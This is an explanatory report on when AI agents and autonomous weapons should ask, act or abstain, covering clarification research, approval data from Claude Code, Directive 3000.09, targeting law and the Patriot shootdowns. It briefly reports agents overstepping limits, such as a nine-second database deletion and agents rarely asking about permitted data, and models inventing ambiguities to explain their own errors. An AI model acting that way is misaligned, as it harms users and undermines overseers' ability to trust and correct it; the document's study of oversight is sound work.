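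An agent can also learn what someone wants by taking a reversible action and letting them correct it. Suppose the agent can move the test copy to a folder from which the developer can restore it. If it moves the wrong database, she has to notice and say so, which reduces the value by 3. The expected value of acting is then 10 − 0.1 × 3 = 9.7, compared with 9 for asking first.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that also considers whether the user could correct it after it acts. The agent simulates the user's likely answers to a question and her likely corrections to an action, then asks or acts depending on which has the higher net value. When simulated users could correct its answers to their ambiguous questions, the agent often calculated that asking for clarification first had no advantage.

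They also tested it on planning household tasks to suit a user's preferences, where it satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The new method also beat an agent that always asked, by about six percentage points. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the more they reasoned, which suggests that the extra reasoning went toward settling on an interpretation instead of checking it.

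### Two scores instead of one

A single confidence score can't tell an agent whether to ask. An agent shopping for "a shirt" might have low confidence because the shop sells 400 similar shirts or because the user didn't give a size, and only the missing size calls for a question. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* therefore has the model give two scores at every step:

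1. The model rates its doubt about the request. A score of 0 means that the request settles everything, 0.5 that the user probably has a preference she didn't state, and 1 that critical details are missing.
2. It chooses an action and rates its confidence that the action will help.
3. If the doubt about the request is at least 0.5, it must ask for clarification instead of acting.

The test used online shopping and simulated household tasks, with details removed from half the instructions. On the household tasks, GPT-5.1 with a single score asked for clarification on 26% of the incomplete instructions, and 64% of the tasks it asked about were incomplete. With two scores, these figures rose to 48% and 94%. GLM-4.7 improved even more at shopping, where it asked about 83% of the incomplete instructions with two scores, up from 30% with one.

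GPT-5.1 did badly on the shopping tasks with either method. With two scores, it asked about only 10.5% of the incomplete instructions, and most of the instructions it asked about were complete. On the household tasks, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 reduced the share of incomplete instructions that GPT-5.1 asked about from 48% to 4%, probably because the prompt told the model to give 0.5 when a single preference was missing.

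The extra scoring also distracted the agents. Average success across five models and five sets of tasks fell from 28.6% with one score to 27.0% with two. In many of the new failures, the agent had reasoned at length about whether the request was complete but very little about what to do. On one set of realistic website tasks with no details removed, GPT-5.1's success fell from 32% to 19%.

### Choosing a question by information gain

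Once an agent has decided to ask, it has to choose a question. Agents often compare questions by **information gain**, which is how much the answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty. Researchers usually measure uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when one possibility is certain and rises as more possibilities become equally likely. Eight equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the right one.

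Information gain doesn't take the stakes into account. Suppose the agent could ask the developer which of eight equally likely names she wants for a log file, or which database she wants to delete, the test copy or the archive. Her answer about the file name would provide 3 bits of information. If there is a 90% chance that she means the test copy, her answer about the database would provide only 0.47 bits, but asking could prevent the loss of the archive. For this reason, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use the value of information instead.

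Information gain is easier to calculate, though, because nobody has to put a price on each outcome. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, used it to generate training examples without human labels:

1. Five different language models answer the same request, and software groups the answers by meaning.
2. The request counts as ambiguous if the entropy of the groups is at least 0.45. With five models, a single dissenting answer is enough.
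3. Another model judges separately whether the request lacks essential details. If the two tests disagree, a further model decides.
4. For ambiguous requests, a model writes three questions and simulates the user's answers. The five models then answer the original request again with each new piece of information, and the question that most reduces their disagreement becomes the training example.

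Yang and colleagues used about 10,000 of these examples to train a model with eight billion parameters to decide by itself whether to ask a question and what to ask. On three tests of whether a request needed clarification, it was right 82%, 87% and 65% of the time. An earlier system trained on about 120,000 examples scored 81%, 90% and 64%. No system in the comparison scored above 65% on the third test, a broad collection of requests called CLAMBER, so recognizing ambiguity was still hard.

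Choosing questions by information gain helped. In a version trained without that step, 43% of questions were about the right missing detail, compared with 55% with it.

### Answering, asking or abstaining

Disagreement between answers can mean that a request is ambiguous or that the models don't know the facts. Asking the user usually helps only if the request is ambiguous.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, tested whether a model can choose among these three options by reading its own answers. The model first answers a question ten times, then gets all ten answers back with instructions for interpreting them. If they mostly agree, it should answer. If they interpret the question differently, it should ask which meaning the user intends. If they interpret the question the same way but conflict on the facts, it should abstain. After the user replies to a clarifying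 question, the model repeats the process and either answers or abstains.

Baan and colleagues tested six models, the strongest of which was Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,832 questions, 58.5% of them ambiguous. In one, the user wants to know who the female singer on "Gimme Shelter" is. Merry Clayton sang on the recording and Lisa Fischer on tour, so the model should ask which performance the user means. Without special instructions, the models asked for clarification or abstained on only 3% of the questions.

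With the best instructions for each model, accuracy on the questions where models didn't abstain rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points. Some of that gain came from skipping hard questions, but the models generally skipped ones they were likely to get wrong. When Qwen3-14B had to answer the questions on which it would have abstained, it got about 12% right, compared with 69% of those it chose to answer directly.

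The models were much worse at deciding when to ask. Depending on the model, between 55% and 64% of the questions they chose to clarify were ambiguous, close to the share among all the questions. Sometimes a model explained its own mistakes with an ambiguity that didn't exist. For example, if its ten answers named different actors for the same film role, it might ask which version of the film the user meant when there was only one.

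Clarifying what the user means also can't give a model knowledge it lacks. When Baan and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the user's intended meaning, its accuracy rose only from 33.1% to 33.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had more of the relevant knowledge, so the same information raised its accuracy from 59.1% to 68.7%.

### Practising on simulated users

An agent needs thousands of conversations to learn when to ask, so researchers usually have another language model play the user. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way, called a clarifier, to help customer-service agents. After each of the agent's actions, the clarifier decides whether to ask the user something.

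The clarifier's reward depends on how much an exchange helps it predict the user's true goal, which the researchers know. They compare the probability that the clarifier assigns to a written statement of the goal before and after the answer. The reward is the average increase in log-probability per token. For a goal 50 tokens long, a reward of 0.15 means the full statement has become about 1,800 times as likely. Not asking earns zero, while a distracting question can earn a negative reward.

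How the simulated user behaves matters just as much, because if the user reveals the whole goal in reply to any question, the clarifier can earn a high reward by asking "Could you tell me more?" every time. Deng and colleagues therefore used a simulated user that gave details only in reply to specific, relevant questions.

The clarifier was trained on retail tasks and tested with five agents on new retail tasks and on airline tasks. Average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, and the clarifier asked 1.2 questions per task. An untrained clarifier several times larger asked 2.6 questions per task and reduced success to 23.0%. Most of the gain came from the airline tasks, but there were only 50 of them, so the improvement of 5.4 percentage points on those tasks amounts to fewer than three extra successes per agent.

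Training worked less well when the reward was another language model's rating of the questions. Success on airline tasks with one agent fell from 14.3% to 8.0%. As Deng and colleagues raised the limit on the number of questions, success rose from about 15% to more than 21%, then levelled off or fell, probably because the longer conversations distracted the agent.

Even a perfect clarifier would have left most of these tasks unsolved, because most of the agent's failures had causes other than missing instructions. The agent that succeeded 15.4% of the time without help succeeded 17.8% of the time with the trained clarifier, and only 18% when it had the user's full instructions from the start.

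Simulated users also make asking look easier than it is. In the test of two scores, a single request for clarification, however badly phrased, revealed the complete original instruction. Baan and colleagues took more care by having their simulated user say "I don't know" to irrelevant or unanswerable questions. But all these simulated users knew exactly what they wanted and always replied, whereas real users may not have thought about the missing detail, may answer a different question or may not be there to reply. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that real answers can be incomplete or ambiguous, and that their reward can't be calculated when nobody knows the user's true goal.

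### Failing to notice that something is missing

All these methods need some sign of doubt, and agents often show none. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) removes information that agents need for their tasks and gives them a tool for asking a person. With complete information, models solved 75–89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to judge when to ask, they solved only 4–24%, although they could have obtained the missing information by asking. Training that rewarded well-chosen questions improved the judgment of a model with 32 billion parameters, so models can learn this skill at least partly.

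Agents seem particularly unlikely to ask about limits on what they may do. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents rarely asked for clarification when a task's constraints were unclear. It recommends that users specify in advance which data an agent may open, which operations it may perform and which changes need approval. For example, permission to read a report doesn't necessarily include permission to open the records behind it, and an agent might not infer that from the goal.

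Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied why models fail to show doubt. In their puzzle, a person sees a target pattern and an AI model sees 24 pieces, many alike. The person describes a piece, and the model has to find and place it. An instruction such as "the pink spiral piece" is ambiguous if two pieces match it. The researchers gave three models recorded instructions from people and measured how often they asked for clarification.

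| Model | Asked when it saw the pieces as images | Asked when it read a description of them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 | 16.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.2% | 8.8% |

With images, GPT-5 asked a question roughly twice as often on turns where the AI in the original recording had chosen the wrong piece (22%) as on turns where that AI had chosen correctly (11%). With text descriptions, there was no clear difference. GPT-5.5 asked much less than GPT-5, although about a third of its placements were wrong, so newer models don't necessarily ask more.

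The models detected some kinds of ambiguity but missed others. When Poelitz and colleagues made the instructions vaguer, the error rate rose from 0% to 77%, and stated doubt more than doubled. When they kept the instructions the same but added pieces that looked like the right one, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but stated doubt hardly changed. The models often switched to a look-alike and reported almost as much confidence in it as they had in the right piece.

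A rule that triggers a question when doubt is high can fail when the agent doesn't recognize an ambiguity. A coding agent may notice that "clean up the old database" is vague, but if two databases have nearly identical names, it may confidently pick one without considering the other. Lowering the threshold for asking would then mostly produce more questions about other things. Always listing databases with similar names before a deletion would be more likely to help, because that check doesn't depend on the agent's doubt.

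### How often a deployed agent asks

Data from real use are scarce, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous and encourages other developers to do the same with their models.

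Claude Code most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13% of cases, and it deferred to the user by asking for approval of an action in 11%.

Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In some of these cases, Claude probably should have asked first. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

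These figures show that a widely used agent asks questions, and asks more when the work is harder, but not whether it asks the right ones. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that features such as a planning mode may affect how often it stops. Claude also did the classifying, because privacy rules prevented people from reading the sessions.

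The data also don't measure how much the questions annoyed people. The burden probably depends on the questions' timing as well as their number. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research on office work in which the effect of an interruption depended on when it came, and people needed time to recover from badly timed ones. An agent that collects its questions and asks them before it starts will usually be less disruptive than one that sends them one at a time while it works. But it can't ask questions in advance if they arise only from what it finds along the way.

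### When approval becomes automatic

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve every action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned these approvals off completely in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, on about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step.

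That is plausible, and a reasonable way to supervise work that people can undo. It doesn't help with an action that finishes before anyone can react, like the nine-second database deletion described at the beginning.

Having a person approve every action isn't a good safeguard either. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. The person would review about 125 actions for each irreversible one, and would have little reason to read most of them carefully. Anthropic argues that rules requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would eliminate most of these reviews, provided that the agent, or software around it, could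 recognize such actions.

The content of an approval request also matters. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded exchanges from the puzzle and asked whether they would accept the AI's latest placement. The AI had chosen the right piece only 36% of the time.

| What people saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
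| The message and an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with warnings that researchers added to about half of the errors | 74% | 36% |
| The message and description, with warnings based on the AI's own doubt | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

People's approval was useless as a check when they saw only the original message, which often just repeated the instruction. An exact description helped them catch wrong placements without making them reject more of the right ones. For a coding agent, this would mean giving the database's full name, size and date of last use when requesting approval, instead of just asking "OK to delete the old database?"

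Warnings helped a great deal when the researchers, who knew the answers, chose which placements to flag. When the warnings were based on the AI's own uncertainty, people rejected many correct placements and still accepted half of the wrong ones. People accepted 49% of correct placements that carried a mistaken warning, compared with 87% of the same placements without one.

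## Weapons that break off an attack when unsure

A coding agent can usually put off an irreversible step until someone has checked it. An armed drone may have only seconds to act, its operator may be out of contact, and nobody can undo a strike on the wrong vehicle. Governments already have rules about when a weapon should hold back, some in treaties nearly fifty years old.

### What a weapon does instead of firing

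A weapon can abstain by ending an attack under way or by never starting one, as when a drone searches an area, finds nothing that matches its orders and flies home. A weapon can also leave the decision to an operator.

Some weapons that could act alone defer to a human operator because their users want them to. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can recognize and track targets by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the company's head, an operator still decides whether each attack goes ahead.

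Holding fire or breaking off an attack can also do harm. A missile that breaks off in mid-flight still comes down somewhere, and an air-defence crew that holds fire on a real incoming missile may be killed.

### Limits, sensor checks and estimates of doubt

The simplest trigger for breaking off an attack is a **fixed limit** on time or area, which the commander sets before launch. The weapon needs only a clock and a way to track its position to apply it. Engineers can test such a limit thoroughly, but it gives no information about who or what is inside the area.

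A **sensor check** tests for a particular signal. The Israeli Harpy drone, in use since the early 1990s, attacks radars by homing in on their transmissions, so it has nothing to attack if no radar is transmitting. The signal shows that a radar is switched on, but not who is standing next to it.

Many targets give off no such signal. For these, a weapon can use a learned model's estimate of its own uncertainty, for example by attacking only if a classifier is confident enough that an object is a tank. This can work for far more kinds of target than a sensor check, but it depends on how well the model is calibrated.

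A weapon can pass all of these checks and still attack something that nobody chose. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. At 30 km/h, a tank could be anywhere within 10 km, an area of more than 300 square kilometres. The drones may be within their time and area limits, and their classifiers may give a 99% probability that an object is a tank. But the commander approved an attack on one formation, and the drones can't determine whether this tank belonged to it. Asking the commander would resolve this uncertainty, but a better classifier wouldn't, because the uncertainty is about what the commander authorized.

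### The clause in Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 sets US policy on such weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the original *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Both versions define an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Both also require weapons to stop or consult an operator in some circumstances, but the wording of that requirement changed.

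| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the attack | Time | Time, area, and other relevant environmental and operational constraints |
| If the weapon can't keep to them | "terminate engagements or seek additional human operator input before continuing the engagement" | "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement" |
| What training and testing must do | "ensure" that weapons behave this way | "provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
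| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that lose contact | Must not select and attack new targets | No matching rule |

The change from "seek" to "obtain" matters when a weapon asks for input and nobody answers. A lenient reader of the 2012 text could argue that the weapon had sought input and was free to continue the attack. The 2023 text requires it to end the attack, because it has not obtained any input. The department may have intended both words to have the same effect, but "obtain" is clearer.

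The 2023 version is weaker in other respects. "Sufficient confidence" is a lower standard than "ensure", though a more realistic one, because no amount of testing can ensure how a weapon will behave in war. Dropping the rule about lost contact probably matters less than it seems, because a semi-autonomous weapon is by definition intended to attack only what an operator has selected. A weapon meant to choose new targets whenever it lost contact would therefore count as autonomous, and most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use.

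In both versions, the clause applies when the weapon can't complete the attack within the limits the commander intended. Neither explicitly requires the weapon to stop because the target's identity is uncertain. A commander could make a minimum confidence level one of the "operational constraints", and the clause would then cover doubt about the target. Otherwise, it works mainly as a fixed limit. Either way, it wouldn't stop a weapon that misidentifies a target with high confidence.

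If a weapon must get an answer before it continues an attack, an enemy can make it break off by jamming its radio link. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, points out in *Defining Autonomy* (published after June 2026) that most drones already depend on a continuous link that jamming, terrain or distance can cut. This weakness is a major reason armies want weapons that can act without a link. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly find, choose and attack targets where radio doesn't work.

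CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every attack its autonomous weapons make. It wants the US military to experiment with autonomy in its own exercises. The military could do that and still require weapons to break off an attack when unsure, and exercises would be a good place to find out how often they break off needlessly.

### The update ordered in June 2026

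On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). It is unclear whether the department has issued the update, or how a new version would treat the clause on ending an attack. The 2023 version is still the latest with a known public text.

The memorandum doesn't mention breaking off an attack. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action, which fits well with the clause. It also requires them to be "robust", which it defines as maintaining a level of performance even outside their intended operating conditions. A weapon that stops attacking when it leaves those conditions could seem to fail this test, unless the department counts correctly holding fire as good performance,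 which it could clarify with one sentence in an update.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the secretary of defense to warn about a rushed revision. Gallego (2026) argued that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on US or allied troops and on civilians in countries that host US forces. An adversary might even trick a hastily built weapon into such an attack, hoping the host country would then restrict US access to its bases.

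In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that a human operator has always been "in the loop" under the existing directive. The directive's 2023 text doesn't use that phrase. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and people can exercise that judgment when they approve a design or launch a weapon, long before the weapon picks a target.

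Congress may write some of these requirements into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. It would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or end its attack, and that the weapon have fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control. It was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the draft, and the House version left more to the Pentagon.

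CSIS would also extend the directive to the software that fuses sensor data, assigns targets and commands many weapons at once. This would close a gap, because a missile that breaks off when it leaves its permitted area offers little protection if the software has already assigned it the wrong building inside that area.

### What the law requires in case of doubt

The main treaty rules come from the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states are parties to it. The United States has signed but not ratified it.

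Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. Article 52 has a narrower rule for objects. If something normally has a civilian use, such as a house, a school or a place of worship, and there is doubt about whether it is contributing to military action, attackers must presume that it isn't. The rule doesn't clearly cover things that armies and civilians both use regularly, such as a lorry on a main road.

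**Article 57** requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

The phrase "becomes apparent" is hard to apply to autonomous weapons. If a school bus stops beside a tank after launch, a pilot may see it and turn away. If nobody is watching and the weapon can't recognize a bus, the bus never becomes apparent to anyone. Although one could argue that the attacker has then broken no rule, the better reading is that the duty to take feasible precautions applies earlier, so a commander shouldn't send a weapon that can't notice such a change to a place where the change is likely. A short time limit helps because less can change in two minutes than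 in two hours.

The US government holds that these duties belong to people. According to the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, the law requires commanders to use a weapon lawfully but doesn't require the weapon itself to make legal judgments. On this view, a weapon's ability to break off an attack is one way a commander can comply.

States have discussed more specific rules in Geneva for over a decade. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement, and campaigners accused Russia and the United States of preventing stronger language.

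### How much doubt is enough

Taken literally, Article 50 would forbid an attack on a person whenever there was any doubt. Few states read it that way, since there is nearly always some doubt in war. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule applies only to "substantial doubt" that remains after assessing the available information. It added that the rule doesn't override a commander's duty to protect their own troops.

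The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a different test in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. It held that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable, given the circumstances and available information, to believe that the person is a combatant. The International Committee of the Red Cross took a similar position in its 2009 guidance, which calls for the certainty that people can reasonably achieve in the circumstances rather than the strict standard of a criminal trial.

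Earlier editions of the US *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. Since July 2023, the manual has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets.

None of these tests includes a number, but a weapon that relies on a classifier needs a numerical threshold for attacking. If its designers set the threshold at 90%, about ten of every 100 attacks on objects that score exactly 90% will hit something that isn't a military target, even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated. A soldier who made one of those mistakes could say the belief was reasonable at the time, but the designers knew beforehand that about ten would happen, though not which ones.

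Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss argued in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019) that the certainty required for an attack should depend on what is at stake, including the value of the target and the likely harm to civilians. This is close to Chow's rule. Their standard would require less certainty to attack a missile about to hit a city than to attack a parked lorry. But a sliding standard also gives a commander who badly wants to destroy a target a reason to accept weaker evidence about what it is.

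The British exception for the safety of troops is less persuasive when the weapon has no crew. A soldier at a checkpoint who waits to see whether an approaching car is a bomb may die. When a drone waits, only the drone is at risk, unless people on the ground are relying on it for protection.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made this point central to a design that the US Army helped to fund. Because a robot doesn't need to protect itself, he argued, it can afford to hold fire until it is sure. His book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) describes an **ethical governor**, a piece of software that sits between the program that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. It forbids force by default and allows it only if the proposal passes a series of tests:

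1. The governor converts sensor data into statements about the situation, such as "the target is in a cemetery".
2. It checks these against prohibitions from the laws of war. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. It checks that at least one instruction, such as a rule of engagement for the mission, positively calls for force. If none does, the weapon holds fire even though nothing forbids the attack.
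4. It searches for a combination of weapon, aim and firing position that keeps the expected harm to civilians acceptable for a target of that importance. If it can't find one, the weapon holds fire.

Arkin and colleagues tested a prototype in simulation. One test drew on a 2006 case in which US forces in Afghanistan held fire on a group of Taliban fighters at a funeral. The simulated drone found a similar group, and the governor blocked the attack because they were in a cemetery.

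A related component made the robot more cautious after mistakes. It kept a running score, which Arkin called "guilt", that rose when an attack did more harm than the software had predicted. Above certain levels, the robot lost the use of some or all of its weapons. The score couldn't fall during a mission. An operator could override the governor.

The most serious objection is that a real weapon could get step 1 wrong. In the simulation, the software received a correct description of its surroundings, but a real weapon would have to produce that description itself. If it reported mourners as fighters in an open field, every later test would work as designed and the governor would permit the attack. Noel Sharkey, another roboticist, argued that no available sensors could reliably distinguish fighters from civilians, particularly where fighters wear no uniform. The governor can require a high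 level of confidence, but this doesn't prevent a prohibited attack if the classifier assigns high confidence to a wrong identification.

In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic doubted that programmers could specify in advance how to judge whether civilian harm would be "excessive", because that depends on the whole situation. Step 4 needs a value for the target's military importance and another for each kind of civilian harm, and somebody has to choose those values before the mission, without knowing the situation.

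Arkin accepted that recognizing targets was very hard, but replied that critics should compare robots with soldiers as they actually behave. He cited a 2006 survey in Iraq by the US Army's medical service, in which fewer than half of soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about 10% reported mistreating them. The comparison is fair, and it could favour a robot that never acts out of anger or fear. But it requires evidence of how often the robot misidentifies people, which a simulation with perfect descriptions can't provide.

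### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Some of the best public evidence about automated identification in war concerns the Patriot, a US air-defence system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two allied aircraft and killed three people.

On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's software classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent the standard coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack, and fired, killing both of the Tornado's crew.

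The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the Patriot's criteria for recognizing such a missile were too broad, because they covered every type in the world rather than those Iraq might have had. The Tornado's equipment for answering the query had probably failed. The Patriot's crew had trained to recognize generic threats but not false alarms, and their battery lacked full communications with headquarters. The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

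On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. US Central Command investigated and found that the system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, on 24 March, a US F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had apparently locked on to it, but nobody was hurt.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It found that the system did very well against ballistic missiles, its intended targets, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success in nine engagements. It also found that the electronic identification of friendly aircraft had worked poorly, that the system was largely automatic, and that its operators had learned to trust the software. This reliance on automation suited a heavy missile attack, but there were only nine missiles and about 41,000 flights by coalition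 aircraft.

With so few missiles among so many flights, even a very accurate classifier is dangerous. If the software mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms over 41,000 flights. With nine real alarms in the same period, roughly three alarms in ten would be false. An operator who knew only that the software was right about 99.99% of aircraft would probably trust every alarm.

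The Patriot cases also show that giving the decision back to a person doesn't help much by itself. A person made the decision to fire on the Tornado, but had only a minute, a display that mislabeled the aircraft, and no training in questioning the label. The lack of a radio reply seemed to confirm the label, although a friendly aircraft with broken equipment would have been as silent as an enemy missile. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, and changes to the software, displays and training. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the incidents, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are poor at supervising a system that is nearly always right, and that brief training doesn't fix this.

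Waiting would also have been risky, because if the Tornado had been an anti-radiation missile, a crew that held fire to see whether its path changed might have been killed.

### From forest to desert

Engineers wrote the criteria that the Patriot used in 2003, so investigators could read them and see that they were too broad. A learned model instead relies on millions or billions of numbers set in training, and its developers find out where it works mainly by testing it.

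Suppose engineers train a model to recognize tanks from photographs taken in forests, and the army then uses it in a desert. Like the tank classifier that measured brightness, the model may have learned to rely partly on features that accompany tanks in forests, such as broken branches or a dark shape against leaves. In the desert, it might mistake the dark shape of a rock or a water tank against pale sand for a military tank.

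A fixed limit wouldn't catch the problem, because the weapon could be operating exactly where and when its commander intended. A threshold on the model's confidence might not catch it either. The model could give the same scores in the forest and the desert, even if 95% of the objects that scored above the threshold were tanks in forest tests and only 60% were tanks in the desert.

Designers can add a detector for unfamiliar images, but it would probably flag everything in the desert, so the weapon would never attack there, which is safe but makes it useless. The army could make the detector less sensitive until the weapon worked again, but would lose much of the protection. The sound remedy is to collect data from the desert, retrain the model and test it again, though an army at war may not have time.

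The directive's rules cover this case fairly well on paper. An autonomous weapon that has passed senior review needs a new one if its intended environment, targets or software "substantially differ" from what officials approved. Commanders must also use weapons in a way consistent with their testing. But many changes are less obvious than a move from forest to desert, such as overnight snow in a place where officials have already approved a weapon. Katrina Manson reported in Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) that soldiers in one US Army corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while the Pentagon's Maven targeting software was right about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow.

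The enemy also chooses some of the conditions. It can paint its vehicles, build decoys or park beside a clinic. It can gain by making a weapon hold fire on a real tank or hit something that causes outrage. A test set gathered before the war can't include tricks that the enemy invents afterwards.

### Testing how a weapon fails

The 2023 directive defines "failure" broadly to include lost communications, jamming, decoys, software errors, operators' mistakes and unanticipated situations. Under this definition, minimizing failure means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, not "never engaging targets". The department therefore recognizes that a weapon can hold back too often. The directive gives no acceptable rate for either error, but it assigns a senior official to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

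Weapons must go through realistic tests against an opponent who adapts, and testers have to look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. The rules also refer to a weapon's **operating states**, meaning its condition at a given moment. Searching with a working radio link might be one state, and searching after losing it another. Testers must identify any new states that a software change creates and check that the change hasn't weakened critical safety features. If a change affects how the weapon moves between states, they may have to test the whole system again. These tests matter for breaking off an attack because the weapon has to switch correctly from attacking to stopping when something has already gone wrong.

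Testing enough cases is hard. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon fails to break off an attack in fewer than one in 1,000 cases where it should, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. The result applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, three times of day and two kinds of camouflage make 120 combinations, and testing each one separately would take 360,000 trials. Many of these trials can be simulated if the simulation reproduces whatever causes the model's errors.

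The 2012 directive required testing after any later change to a weapon. The 2023 version requires such testing as directed by the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, so more depends on that office. According to Liang, the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, while the Senate draft would make it responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work as expected. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews in urgent cases, but not the general requirement that weapons end an attack or obtain operator input.

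Rules also help only if programmes follow them. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, described an October review by Congress's watchdog in which officials said that AI projects don't always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines. The review included work on target recognition.

The Senate draft would create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful for judging whether a weapon abstains well. A wrongful attack usually leads to an inquiry, as the Patriot shootdowns did, but a weapon that almost attacks a bus and breaks off at the last moment may leave no other trace.

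## From weapons to general agents: the argument premise by premise

Armies want a weapon to break off an attack when it can't keep to its limits. Alignment researchers want something similar from a **general agent**, meaning one that takes on many kinds of task, such as a coding or office agent. This suggests an argument by analogy:

1. Abstention can make a weapon safer.
2. General agents resemble weapons in the ways that matter.
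3. Therefore, abstention can make general agents safer too.

Most of the difficulty is in step 2. Abstention helps only under certain conditions, seven of which are important enough to test separately. If a condition holds for weapons but not for agents, the analogy fails on that condition. If it doesn't hold for some weapons either, step 1 is also in doubt.

### Three cases

A weapon searching for a radar, such as the Harpy drone, is the most favourable case. It can circle for a long time while it searches, according to *HARPY* (2025), a brochure from the drone's manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries.

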